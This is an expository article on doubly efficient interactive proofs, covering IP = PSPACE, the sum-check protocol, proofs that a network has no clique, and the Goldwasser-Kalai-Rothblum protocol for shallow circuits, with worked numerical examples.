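# Does every polynomial-time computation have a doubly efficient interactive proof?

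## Interactive proofs with an efficient prover

In an interactive proof, a prover exchanges messages with a verifier to convince it that a claim is true. The verifier distrusts the prover and has far less computing power. When computer scientists began studying these proofs in 1985, they required only the verifier to be fast and put no limit on the prover's computing time. A doubly efficient interactive proof limits both parties. The verifier works for little longer than it takes to read the input, and a prover with a true claim needs only a feasible amount of computing to defend it. With such a proof, the owner of a weak computer could give a long calculation to someone else's stronger machine and check the answer without redoing the work. Researchers have built these proofs for several large families of computations, but whether they exist for every feasible computation is an open problem.

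### Time, memory and depth

Complexity theory deals mostly with yes-or-no problems. An input is a string of n bits. The running time T of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it takes on such an input. Its space S is the number of memory cells it uses, not counting those that hold the input if the algorithm only reads them. Theorists study how T and S grow with n and mostly ignore constant factors. Doubling the length of the input multiplies a running time of n^3 by eight, whereas adding a single bit is enough to double a running time of 2^n.

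Depth measures how sequential a computation is. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes the AND, OR or NOT of one or two bits, and each input length has its own circuit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on one another can run at the same time, so depth is roughly the time the computation would take on hardware with unlimited parallelism.

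Four classes of problems come up repeatedly, and the largest of the everyday ones is P, the problems that some algorithm solves in at most a fixed power of n steps ("polynomial time"). For example, suppose a firm has a list of which employees can do which jobs, and wants to know whether it can fill every job with a different person. The number of possible assignments is enormous, but standard matching algorithms solve the problem in polynomial time. Theorists use P as the formal stand-in for "feasible", although an algorithm that takes n^50 steps would be too slow to use in practice.

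L is the class of problems solvable in logarithmic space, meaning that S grows only like log n. For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20, so the algorithm can store a few positions in the input and a few counters, but nowhere near the whole input. That is enough to check whether a long text reads the same backwards, by comparing the letters at two positions that start at opposite ends and move inwards.

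The class NC consists of problems that parallel hardware can solve very quickly. These problems have circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth, meaning depth at most a fixed power of log n, where n is the input length. Usually, a simple program must also be able to print the circuit for each n. An example is deciding whether a million receipts exceed a budget. With enough clerks working in parallel, they can add the receipts in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and reach the total in twenty rounds.

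PSPACE, finally, allows any polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. An everyday example is a word game in which players take turns naming places from a fixed list. Each name must begin with the last letter of the one before, no name may be repeated, and a player who is stuck loses. To determine whether the first player can force a win, a program can try every line of play, backtracking as it goes. It needs to store only the current line, which is never longer than the list, but the number of lines may be exponential.

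L is contained in NC, NC in P, and P in PSPACE. The last inclusion holds because an algorithm can access at most a fixed number of new memory cells in each step. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, though most complexity theorists expect it to be.

### Questions the prover cannot predict

The simplest way to convince someone of a claim is to give them a written certificate. If the firm can fill its jobs, for example, a list of who does each job is a certificate. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers all have certificates of polynomial length that a verifier can check in polynomial time.

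Interaction alone does not let a verifier check more problems than it could by reading a written proof. Arora and Barak (2007) show this with a short argument in *Computational Complexity*. If the verifier is deterministic, the prover can work out every question in advance, write down the whole exchange, and submit it as a certificate. The problems that such a verifier can check are therefore exactly those in NP.

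Coin tosses change the situation. Arora and Barak illustrate this with Marla, who says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi, and Arthur, who doubts it. While Marla's back is turned, Arthur tosses a coin to decide which drink goes on the left, then pours them into unmarked cups. Marla tastes them and says which is which. They do this fifty times. If Marla cannot taste any difference, she has a one in two chance of guessing right each time, so her chance of being right all fifty times is one in 2^50, or about one in a quadrillion. Fifty correct answers would therefore convince Arthur in a way that no written statement from her could.

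A mathematical version of the test uses two networks that may or may not be the same up to a renaming of their points. The prover claims that they differ. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles the names of its points, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same up to renaming, the shuffled copy contains no information about the verifier's choice, so any prover will be wrong half the time.

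The general definition follows this pattern. An interactive proof for a yes-or-no problem consists of a verifier, who runs in polynomial time and may toss coins, and a prescribed strategy for the prover. Both see the input x, exchange messages for some number of rounds, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects. Two conditions must hold:

- Completeness: if the answer on x is yes, the verifier accepts with probability 1 when the prover follows the prescribed strategy.
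- Soundness: if the answer on x is no, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/2, whatever strategy the prover follows.

The figure 1/2 is a convention. Running the protocol k times and accepting only if every run succeeds reduces the chance of error to 2^(-k), so about twenty runs bring it below one in a million. The probability is over the verifier's coins alone and doesn't depend on how often provers lie or how typical the input is.

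Goldreich (2017) stresses in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* that completeness and soundness refer to different provers. Completeness concerns only the honest prover's strategy, while soundness concerns every strategy, including those that no physical machine could carry out. Limiting the honest prover's running time therefore makes a proof system more useful without weakening its security, since soundness still holds against cheating provers with unlimited computing power.

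Limiting the power of cheating provers, by contrast, weakens the guarantee. Soundness against every prover, however powerful, is called statistical soundness. Computational soundness protects the verifier only against provers with limited computing power, typically polynomial time, and cryptographers call a protocol that offers only this an argument. An argument usually rests on an unproved assumption that some problem, such as finding two inputs with the same hash value, is too hard for a cheating prover to solve. Interactive proofs as defined above need no such assumption.

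### IP = PSPACE and the price of the prover

Only problems in PSPACE can have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. Arora and Barak note that, for any given verifier, an algorithm with polynomial memory can work out the prover's best strategy, and hence whether any prover could get the verifier to accept. The surprise was that every problem in PSPACE has such a proof. According to the chronology in *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of notes on a Boston University server, on December 13, 1989, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had interactive proofs for problems that involve counting solutions, and on December 26 Shamir had them for all of PSPACE. The theorem is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. It implies that a verifier needs only time polynomial in S and n to check any computation that takes T steps and S memory cells, even when T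 is as large as 2^S. For the word game, a verifier can therefore check in polynomial time who wins, although the only known analyses of the game may take exponentially long.

The honest prover in these early protocols runs in time 2^O(S log S), according to *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). It takes this long because the protocols turn the whole computation into one large algebraic expression, and the prover has to evaluate sums over exponentially many terms.

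For the hardest problems in PSPACE, a long running time for the honest prover is unavoidable. Anyone who can play the honest prover can also solve the problem, by running the prover and the verifier against each other and seeing whether the verifier accepts. So the honest prover can never be much faster than the best algorithm for the problem. But the early provers are also slow on easy problems, where this argument doesn't require them to be. For a problem in L, S is log n, so 2^(S log S) is n^(log log n), which grows faster than any fixed power of n. When n is one million, this is about 10^26 steps, even with the hidden constant set to 1. An algorithm that uses so little memory can take at most polynomially many steps before it repeats itself, so the prover takes far longer than the original computation.

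Early work on interactive proofs ignored the prover's running time because researchers wanted to know what a weak verifier could learn from an all-powerful prover. In their 1985 paper on interactive proofs, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wrote that "it does not matter how long must the prover compute" (quoted by Arora and Barak). László Babai, who introduced a closely related model in the same year, named the all-powerful prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur. Even standard tools of the theory ignore the prover's running time. For example, a theorem of Goldwasser and Sipser converts any interactive proof into one where the verifier sends only the results of its coin tosses, but Berger and colleagues point out that the conversion can make an efficient prover inefficient.

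### A prover without magic

In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) proposed replacing Merlin with a "muggle", the Harry Potter novels' word for a person without magical powers. Their honest prover has to run in polynomial time. The full version (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes the practical uses they had in mind. The SETI@home project sent chunks of radio telescope data to volunteers, whose computers searched them for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A malicious volunteer could report that a chunk contained nothing, and the project would have to repeat the search to find out otherwise. Another example is a sensor on a door that must check the digital signature of an access card but lacks the computing power to do so. It can send the job to a mainframe, but somebody may tamper with the reply on the way. In *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai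 and Xi (2026), the prover is an AI model and the verifier is a human.

Cryptographers had worked with polynomial-time provers before, but their prover typically holds a secret, such as the factors of a large number that it chose itself, and can use the secret to prove things it could not work out without it. The volunteer with a chunk of telescope data has no such secret. The input comes from outside, perhaps from the verifier, and the prover must produce both the answer and the proof by ordinary computation.

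Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient prover "may seem puzzling at first glance". If both parties run in polynomial time, the verifier does not need the prover, because it can simulate the entire conversation by playing the honest prover's part as well as its own. On a yes-input it will accept, by completeness. On a no-input it will usually reject, because soundness holds against every prover strategy, including the honest one. A few repetitions make the answer reliable. A problem can therefore have a polynomial-time honest prover only if a polynomial-time algorithm with coin tosses solves it. Such algorithms are widely thought to solve nothing outside P, so P is about as far as these proofs could reach. A verifier that is only required to run in polynomial time also gains nothing from the exchange, since checking might take as long as the computation itself.

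The verifier has to be much faster than the computation it checks. It needs at least linear time to read its whole input, and the usual requirement is a running time close to linear. For example, on an input of a million bits, a machine that performs a billion steps per second needs about 32 years to run a computation that takes n^3 steps, but only about a fiftieth of a second to run a verifier that takes n log n steps.

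A doubly efficient interactive proof is an interactive proof with statistical soundness in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs in near-linear time. Sometimes one message is enough. In the example of the firm and its jobs, the prover can find a full assignment in polynomial time and send it to the verifier, who only needs to check off the names. Most problems in P have no certificate this obvious, so their proofs have to rely on interaction and the verifier's coin tosses.

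"Near-linear" has two meanings in the literature. Under the strict one, which Vasudevan (2021) builds into the definition in *Computational Efficiency and Delegation*, the verifier's time is at most n times a fixed power of log n. The looser one requires, for each ε > 0, a protocol whose verifier runs in time n^(1+ε). The exponent can then be as close to 1 as one likes, but no single protocol need meet the strict bound, and other quantities, such as the number of rounds, may grow steeply as ε shrinks. According to Goldreich, the known protocols for circuits of small depth meet the strict standard, while those for computations with small memory meet the looser one. The strict bound is better only for very long inputs. For example, n(log n)^2 does not drop below n^1.1 until n passes about 2^143, which is longer than any actual input will ever be. The distinction still matters for the theory,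 because a proof that some problem has no strict protocol might not rule out the looser kind.

Some recent papers use the term more broadly, because they also deal with computations that take longer than polynomial time. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) allows the honest prover time polynomial in T and requires the verifier to run in time significantly less than T. In its main theorem, the verifier runs in time polynomial in n. This saves time for a computation of n^(log n) steps, but it may save none for a problem in P, by the argument about acting out both parts.

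Goldwasser and colleagues constructed doubly efficient proofs for computations with small circuit depth, and in doing so reduced the prover's running time for a general computation from 2^O(S log S) to 2^O(S). This is polynomial when S is logarithmic, as it is for problems in L. But many algorithms in P use n memory cells or more, and for them the bound is still exponential. With a thousand cells and the hidden constant again set to 1, the prover would need 2^1000 steps to prove the result of a computation that may have taken only a billion. The open question is whether every problem in P has an interactive proof with statistical soundness, a polynomial-time honest prover and a near-linear-time verifier.

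## What exactly is asked, and which problems test it

A near-linear verifier for every problem in P is the most ambitious of three related goals. A more modest goal is a verifier that runs in n^c steps, where c is a constant, perhaps 3, that is the same for every problem in P. If c may depend on the problem, the goal is trivial, because the verifier can solve the problem without the prover. If c is fixed at 3, the verifier has to check computations of n^10 and n^100 steps in time n^3, and only the honest prover's running time may grow with the difficulty of the problem.

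The third goal, the broader one from recent papers, measures both parties' running times against the running time T of the computation instead of the length of the input. Berger and colleagues add that a single polynomial in T must bound the prover's time for every T. The requirement that the verifier take "significantly less than T" is loose. A verifier that takes about √T steps would meet it, and could check a computation of 10^24 steps in about 10^12. But when T = n^k, this takes about n^(k/2) steps. That exponent grows with k, so the verifier would not meet the second goal.

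A near-linear verifier would meet the second goal with any c above 1. It is not clear whether the converse holds. An n^c verifier does not get faster if the prover also proves that the verifier's final check would succeed. That check is a polynomial-time computation on the input and the whole conversation, which together are at least n bits long, so verifying it with the same kind of protocol again takes at least n^c steps.

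### One test for each exponent

Complexity theorists often study a whole class through a single complete problem. A problem is P-complete if it lies in P and every other problem in P reduces to it, meaning that a simple program can turn any input of the other problem into an input of the complete problem with the same answer. The standard example is circuit evaluation, the problem of deciding whether a circuit outputs 1, given a list of its gates and the values of its input bits. A doubly efficient proof for circuit evaluation would not settle the question for all of P, because the reduction can produce a circuit much longer than the original input, and the verifier's time limit depends on the length of the original input.

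Circuit evaluation doesn't need a prover, because a verifier can compute the gates in order in linear time. This doesn't help with the rest of P, because reducing a problem to circuit evaluation lengthens the input. The standard reduction turns a computation of n^3 steps into a circuit with at least n^3 gates, which is a billion gates for n = 1,000. A verifier that takes time linear in the circuit's size is then no faster than the original computation. The lengthening is harmless for PSPACE because IP = PSPACE requires only a polynomial-time verifier, and time polynomial in n^3 is still polynomial in n, whereas time near-linear in n^3 is not near-linear in n.

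A better choice of complete problem would not help either, because no problem in P has near-linear-time reductions from every other problem in P. By the time hierarchy theorem, for every k there are problems that deterministic algorithms can solve in n^(k+1) steps but not in n^k. Suppose every problem in P reduced in near-linear time to one problem, which a deterministic algorithm solved in time N^c on inputs of length N. The reductions would lengthen inputs only slightly, so every problem in P would have a deterministic algorithm with exponent barely above c, which contradicts the theorem.

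An infinite family of problems tests whether all of P has doubly efficient proofs. For each k, the k-th problem is to decide whether a program M accepts a string x of length n within n^k steps, given a description of M followed by x. This problem is in P because one can run M for n^k steps. For every problem in P, some program M solves it within n^k steps for some k, apart from a few short inputs whose answers the verifier can store. Writing the description of M in front of x turns an instance of that problem into an instance of the k-th problem and adds only a constant number of bits. A near-linear verifier for the k-th problem therefore gives one for everything solvable in n^k steps, so all of P has doubly efficient proofs exactly when every problem in the family does.

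The case k = 1 is trivial, because the verifier can run M itself. If the problem for even one larger k had no doubly efficient proof, the answer for near-linear verifiers would be no. The answer for fixed exponents would be no only if the time the verifier needs outgrew every fixed power of n as k increased.

These questions are awkward to work with because M can be any program. Natural problems have more structure that a protocol can use, but they test the question only if the verifier cannot solve them in near-linear time by itself.

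### Certificates that are easy to find

In the easiest cases, such as the example of the firm and its jobs, the prover sends a certificate that is easy to find and quick to check, without interaction or coin tosses. Goldreich lists several more such cases.

One is maximum flow, the problem of deciding whether a network of pipes with limited capacities can carry v litres a second from a source to a sink. If it can, the prover sends the amount flowing through each pipe, and the verifier checks that no pipe exceeds its capacity and that every junction passes on what it receives. If it can't, the prover sends a set of pipes with total capacity less than v whose removal cuts the sink off from the source. A classical theorem guarantees that such a set exists whenever the flow is impossible.

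Linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, works the same way. Take the problem of making x + y as large as possible when x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 5. The prover sends the solution x = 2, y = 1, which gives 3. To show that nothing does better, it also sends the weights 1/3 and 1/3. The verifier multiplies each constraint by its weight, adds them, and gets x + y ≤ 3. Linear programming duality guarantees that weights giving a matching bound always exist when there is a best solution. (Solutions can take longer to write down than the problem itself, a formal difficulty that Goldreich resolves by padding the input.)

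Part of Goldreich's 2017 list is out of date. In 2022 Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng and four co-authors found an algorithm that solves maximum flow in m^(1+o(1)) steps on a network with m pipes. The firm's assignment problem is a special case of maximum flow, so under the looser reading of "near-linear", a verifier can now solve both problems without a prover's help.

Two other examples have held up better. A t-clique is a group of t points in a network, each joined to all the others. For a fixed t, the prover can find one in polynomial time by trying all roughly n^t groups, and the verifier only needs to look up t(t−1)/2 links. In 3SUM, the input is a list of n integers, and the question is whether three of them add up to zero. The certificate is the positions of those three integers in the list.

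Coin tosses let a verifier use more kinds of certificates. Suppose the prover sends a table C and claims that it is the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B. In Freivalds's test, the verifier tosses n coins to form a column r of zeros and ones, then compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes only three matrix-by-column multiplications, at about n² steps each. If C is wrong, some row of C − AB has a nonzero entry. Whatever the other coins show, changing the coin at that entry's position changes the product of the row with r, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the error. A false product therefore fails each run of the test with probability at least 1/2.

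### How hard the examples are

Checking a matrix product is now proved to take fewer multiplications than computing it. The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n matrices with n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by August 2026 it had fallen to 2.371177, according to *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post by Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 that October and proved in November that it can go no lower. Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) gives the exact bound, which is that over any field, an arithmetic circuit for the product needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Freivalds's test needs only n², because multiplying by the zeros and ones in r takes only additions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 100 million multiplications for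 the check and at least 500 million multiplications or divisions for the product.

The theorem covers arithmetic circuits, whose gates add, subtract, multiply and divide whole field elements but have no access to the bits of a number. Gasarch notes that the same bound has not been proved for Boolean circuits, which can operate on individual bits. Verifiers in interactive proofs also work on bits, so the theorem does not rule out a verifier that computes the product in near-linear time without a prover's help.

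For 3SUM and t-clique, researchers relied on conjectures, and two of these fell in October 2026. The 3SUM conjecture held that no algorithm takes n^(2−ε) steps for any ε > 0. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier on why people believed it. Many had tried to find a faster algorithm and failed, but he regretted that nothing like the Cook–Levin theorem stood behind the conjecture. (By that theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm for the satisfiability problem SAT would give one for every problem in NP.)

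The conjecture is false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, solve 3SUM in time proportional to n^1.9992. On a list of a million numbers, this is about one per cent below n², ignoring constant factors, whereas a near-linear verifier would be many thousands of times faster. Their method also refutes a conjecture about cliques whose link weights add up to zero. 3SUM remains a fair test, but now only because nobody has found a near-linear algorithm for it.

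The Exponential Time Hypothesis is also false. It held that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that runs in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), times a polynomial. *Simple Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems for Locally-Characterizable Sets* (Goldreich and Rothblum, 2018) had cited the hypothesis as a reason to think t-clique hard, because it implies that the exponent for t-clique must grow in proportion to t. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true.

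So one argument that t-clique is hard no longer holds, but there is still no known fast algorithm for it. The best known methods use matrix multiplication and take about n^(ωt/3) steps, where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent. With ω = 9/4 this is n^(3t/4), which is still far from near-linear when t is large. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), Fortnow used the search for 300 mutual friends on Facebook as his example of a hard problem, and wrote that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group.

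### Checking a sum without adding it up

If a problem is in P, so is its opposite, because swapping an algorithm's yes and no answers solves the opposite problem. So if every problem in P has a doubly efficient proof, there must be one for the claim that a network has no t-clique. The prover would have to rule out all n^t groups of t points, which it can't do by naming a few points.

The tool for this is the sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. It lets the verifier check the sum of a polynomial's values over all ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1, while computing the polynomial at only one point. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 97, for example, 161 becomes 64.

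Take g(x,y) = 3xy + 2x + 1 modulo 97. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 1, 1, 3 and 6, and the prover claims that they add up to 11.

1. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up over the second, and sends the result, g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 7X + 2. The verifier sets X to 0 and to 1, gets 2 and 9, and checks that they add up to 11. It then picks a random challenge between 0 and 96. If the challenge is 5, the polynomial gives 7·5 + 2 = 37, and the prover must now show that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 37.
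2. The prover sends g(5,Y) = 15Y + 11. The values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 26, which add up to 37 as required. The verifier picks a second challenge, 10, and gets 161, which is 64.
3. The verifier computes g(5,10) from the formula. It is 150 + 10 + 1 = 161, again 64, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose that a dishonest prover claims a total of 12. The true polynomial 7X + 2 would fail the verifier's check, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 8X + 2, whose values add up to 12. The two polynomials agree only at X = 0, so any other challenge leaves the prover with another false claim. After the challenge 5, for example, it has to show that g(5,0) + g(5,1) is 42. It can send 20Y + 11, which passes the next check but agrees with the true polynomial 15Y + 11 only at Y = 0. If the next challenge is 10, the prover's polynomial gives 211, which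 is 17 modulo 97, while the verifier computes g(5,10) = 64 and rejects.

In each of the two rounds, a false polynomial matches the true one for at most one of the 97 possible challenges, so a cheating prover escapes detection with probability at most 2/97. For m variables, degree at most d in each, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the protocol takes m rounds and the bound is md/p, because two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. The verifier saves no work on a sum of four terms, but with 30 variables the sum has about a billion terms, and the verifier still makes only 30 short checks and evaluates the polynomial once.

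### Proving that there is no clique

To use the protocol, Goldreich and Rothblum write the number of cliques as a sum of this kind. Let χ(u,v) be 1 if the points u and v are joined and 0 otherwise. The product χ(u,v)·χ(u,w)·χ(v,w) is 1 if u, v and w form a triangle and 0 otherwise. Its sum over all n^3 choices of u, v and w is six times the number of triangles, since each triangle appears in six orders. For general t, the product has one factor for each pair of points, and the total is zero exactly when the network has no t-clique. The total is at most n^t, so a positive total stays nonzero modulo any prime larger than n^t.

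The remaining obstacle is that χ is a table indexed by points, while the verifier's challenges are arbitrary numbers such as 5 and 10. Goldreich and Rothblum number the points in binary, using log n bits for each. For any pattern of bits, there is a polynomial that equals 1 on that pattern and 0 on every other. For 101 it is z₁(1−z₂)z₃, with a factor zᵢ wherever the pattern has a 1 and 1−zᵢ wherever it has a 0. Every link joins two points, so it corresponds to a pattern of 2 log n bits. Adding the polynomials for all the links, with each link taken in both directions, gives a polynomial that agrees with the table on zeros and ones and also has a value everywhere else.

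The parties then run the sum-check protocol on the claim that the total is zero. At the end, the verifier evaluates the product at one random point. For each of the product's t(t−1)/2 factors, the verifier goes through the list of links once and multiplies 2 log n numbers per link, which takes near-linear time in the size of the network. The honest prover needs about n^t steps, roughly as many as trying every group.

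With 1,024 points and t = 3, the polynomial has 30 variables, so the protocol takes 30 rounds. The polynomial has degree at most 2 in each variable, and the prime is above 2^30, so the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 60/2^30, or about one in 18 million. The prover has to sum about a billion terms. The early interactive proofs for PSPACE apply the same protocol to exponentially long sums.

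One-message proofs for these problems are weaker. Goldreich and Rothblum compare their protocol with two for counting t-cliques, in which the prover sends a single message and the verifier tosses coins. The verifier takes about n^(⌊t/2⌋+2) steps in Ryan Williams's proof and about n^(ωt/6) in Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski's, or n^8 and n^4.5 for t = 12 and ω = 9/4. Both are faster than trying all groups of t vertices, but the exponents still grow with t. The interactive verifier takes at most about n² steps, the size of the full table of links, whatever t is.

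### Local conditions

Goldreich and Rothblum extend the method to locally characterizable sets. An input x of length n belongs to such a set exactly when n^c conditions all hold, where c is a constant and each condition is a formula about some of the bits of x. The size of each formula and the number of bits it reads must be at most a fixed power of log n, and an efficient algorithm must be able to print the formulas. For example, the lists in which no three numbers add up to zero form such a set. There is one condition for every choice of three positions, and each condition reads only the three numbers in those positions.

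Replacing "a and b" with the product ab and "not a" with 1 − a turns a formula into a polynomial. The prover then shows that the number of violated conditions is zero. The prover runs in time about n^(c+1), the verifier runs in near-linear time, and the number of rounds is proportional to log n. For three numbers (c = 3), the prover's bound is about n^4, which is much more than it takes to solve the problem but still polynomial. The proof can use fewer rounds if the verifier does more work. With a number of rounds proportional to r, the verifier needs about n^(1+1/r) steps.

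The conditions can also combine "for every" with "there is". For example, a network has no dominating set of size t if for every group of t points there is a point outside the group that is joined to none of them. Goldreich and Rothblum handle any constant number of such alternations.

Checking a general computation of n^k steps also reduces to checking local conditions. Each step changes a few memory cells by a fixed rule, so a complete record of the computation is correct exactly when every small piece of it follows from the pieces just before. But these conditions depend on the record, and the verifier has only the input. At the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier must evaluate a polynomial built from the string that the conditions depend on. It can do this in near-linear time when that string is the input, but the record has at least n^k entries. If the verifier asks the prover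 for the value instead, a dishonest prover can supply whichever number makes the last check succeed.

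## Computations with small circuit depth

In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover supplies the value that the verifier cannot compute and then proves that it is correct. They describe the computation as a layered circuit. Layer 0 holds the output gate, layer d holds the input bits, and each gate reads two values from the next layer. The protocol reduces the prover's claim about the output to a claim about layer 1, then layer 2, and so on, until it reaches a claim about the input, which the verifier can check itself.

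Jin (2024) explains in the lecture notes *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* why the obvious ways of working down a circuit from its output fail. The verifier could ask for the values of the two gates that feed the output, then of the four gates that feed those, but the number of questions doubles with every layer. It could instead follow one of the two wires at random at each gate. But if the prover lies about a single gate just above the inputs of a circuit of depth d, the verifier finds the lie with probability only about 2^(-d), which is less than one in a million for 20 layers. An error-correcting code solves this problem because a lie about one gate changes almost the whole encoding of its layer.

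### From one layer to the next

The code uses the same polynomials as the proof that a network has no clique. Each equals 1 on one pattern of bits and 0 on every other. Each gate in a layer has a binary label of m bits. Multiplying the polynomial for each label by the value of its gate and adding the results gives a polynomial Vᵢ, the encoding of layer i. At the label of a gate, Vᵢ equals the gate's value, but it also has values at all other points, which Jin calls "virtual gates". If two versions of a layer differ in even one gate, their encodings modulo a prime p agree on at most a fraction m/p of all points.

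Suppose that every gate is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. With inputs a and b, the output is 1 − ab. Goldreich writes the relation between neighbouring layers as

Vᵢ₋₁(z) = the sum over all labels u, v, w of E(z,u) · Wᵢ(u,v,w) · (1 − Vᵢ(v)·Vᵢ(w)).

Here Wᵢ, which describes the wiring, is 1 if gates v and w of layer i feed gate u of layer i−1, and 0 otherwise. E(z,u) is 1 if the labels z and u are equal, and 0 otherwise. Both are polynomials, so they also have values at virtual gates. Given a claim about Vᵢ₋₁ at some point z, the two parties proceed as follows.

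1. They run the sum-check protocol on the sum. The verifier's challenges determine random points u, v and w, and the verifier now has to check the value of the product at these points.
2. The verifier computes E and Wᵢ. It cannot compute Vᵢ(v) and Vᵢ(w), so the prover sends both values, and the verifier checks that they give the right product.
3. The prover now has two claims to defend. If it defended them separately, there would be four claims at the next layer and 2^d at the bottom. Instead, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable t, which should describe Vᵢ along the straight line through v and w. The verifier checks that this polynomial gives the two claimed values at v and w, then picks a random point on the line. The claim about Vᵢ at that point is the only one that goes on to the next layer.

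The smallest example is a single NAND gate with input bits 1 and 0. Working modulo 97, the encoding of the input is V(X) = 1 − X. The wiring polynomial is (1−v)w because the gate reads its first input from position 0 and its second from position 1, and E is not needed because there is only one gate. The true output is 1. If the challenges in the sum-check protocol are 5 and 10, the prover must then show that (1−v)w(1 − V(v)V(w)) equals 42 at v = 5 and w = 10. It sends V(5) = −4 and V(10) = −9, which are 93 and 88 modulo 97, and the verifier confirms that they give 42. The points 5 + 5t form the line through 5 and 10, and along it V is −4 − 5t. If the verifier picks t = 3, the remaining claim is that V(20) = −19, or 78, which the verifier confirms by computing V(20) from the input.

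Now suppose the prover claims an output of 0. It can compute all its messages as if both input bits were 1. The polynomials it sends in the sum-check protocol are then zero, the two values are both 1, and the polynomial for the line is the constant 1. These messages are consistent with one another, so they pass the verifier's consistency checks. But the last claim is that V(20) = 1, whereas the input gives 78, so the verifier rejects.

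In a deeper circuit, a prover who starts with a false claim can succeed only if, in some layer, a random challenge happens to turn the false claim into a true one. With binary labels and a wiring polynomial of degree 1 in each variable, Goldwasser and colleagues bound the probability of this by 7m/p per layer, and so by 7md/p over all d layers. For 400 layers with 2^40 gates each, a prime of about 10^12 makes the risk at most about one in nine million.

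### The exact bounds

For log-space uniform circuits of polynomial size and depth d, the verifier runs in time n + d, up to a power of log n, and the honest prover runs in polynomial time. The conversation takes about d·log n rounds, because each layer needs one run of the sum-check protocol over the bits of three labels. The main theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues gives a weaker bound on the verifier's time, n·poly(d, log S), where S is the circuit's size. They write gate labels with digits from a set of at least d elements, so the prover's messages get longer as the circuit gets deeper. Goldreich's version uses only about log n different digits, so the work per layer doesn't grow with the depth.

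Because the verifier's time depends on the sum n + d rather than the product, depth adds little to it until d exceeds the input length n. The theorem therefore covers all problems in log-space uniform NC, as well as problems with polynomial-size uniform circuits of depth about n. For NC, the prover and verifier exchange only polylogarithmically many bits.

A naive implementation of the honest prover takes about S³ steps. According to Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013), earlier work had reduced this to S log S, and Thaler removed the logarithm for a large class of circuits. For these circuits, the prover does only a constant factor more work than evaluating the circuit.

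### What uniformity is for

For each layer, the verifier has to evaluate the wiring polynomial at a random point. For an arbitrary circuit, this means going through all the wires, which takes longer than the verifier is allowed. The theorem therefore requires the circuit to be log-space uniform, meaning a program with logarithmic memory can print it.

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with computations that use logarithmic memory. Such a computation has only polynomially many possible configurations, so a circuit can hold a table of which configuration leads to which in one step. Squaring this table as a matrix gives the configurations reachable in two steps, squaring again gives those reachable in four, and about log T squarings cover a computation of T steps. The circuit's wiring is so regular that the verifier can evaluate the polynomial describing it in polylogarithmic time without the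 prover's help.

For any other log-space uniform circuit, the prover sends the values of the wiring polynomial. A program with logarithmic memory can compute these values, so the prover can use the protocol for log-space computations to prove them correct. Goldreich avoids these extra proofs by applying the main protocol to a larger circuit that first constructs the original circuit and then evaluates it. The larger circuit's wiring is simple enough that the verifier can evaluate its wiring polynomial without the prover's help.

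Jin notes that nobody knows how to do this for circuits that only a general polynomial-time program can print. If the circuit has no short description at all, the verifier can toss its coins before the input arrives, spend time polynomial in the circuit's size computing the wiring values it will need, and store them. This makes the later check fast, but the verifier can use the stored values only once, because the prover learns the coin tosses during the conversation.

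### Where depth becomes the price

On an input of n = 10^6 bits, an algorithm that runs for T = n² steps takes 10^12 steps. Since log n is about 20, a circuit of depth d = log² n for the same problem would have about 400 layers, and the conversation would take about 8,000 rounds. The verifier's work is n + d, or about 1,000,400 steps, times logarithmic factors. Even if those factors come to several hundred, the verifier needs less than a second at a billion steps per second, whereas the algorithm needs about 17 minutes.

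Without such a circuit, one can still simulate the algorithm with a circuit that has at least one layer for each step. Then d and n + d are both at least 10^12. Even ignoring logarithmic factors, the verifier does as much work as the algorithm, and the protocol takes about 2·10^13 rounds. At one millisecond per round, that is more than 600 years, compared with eight seconds for the shallow circuit.

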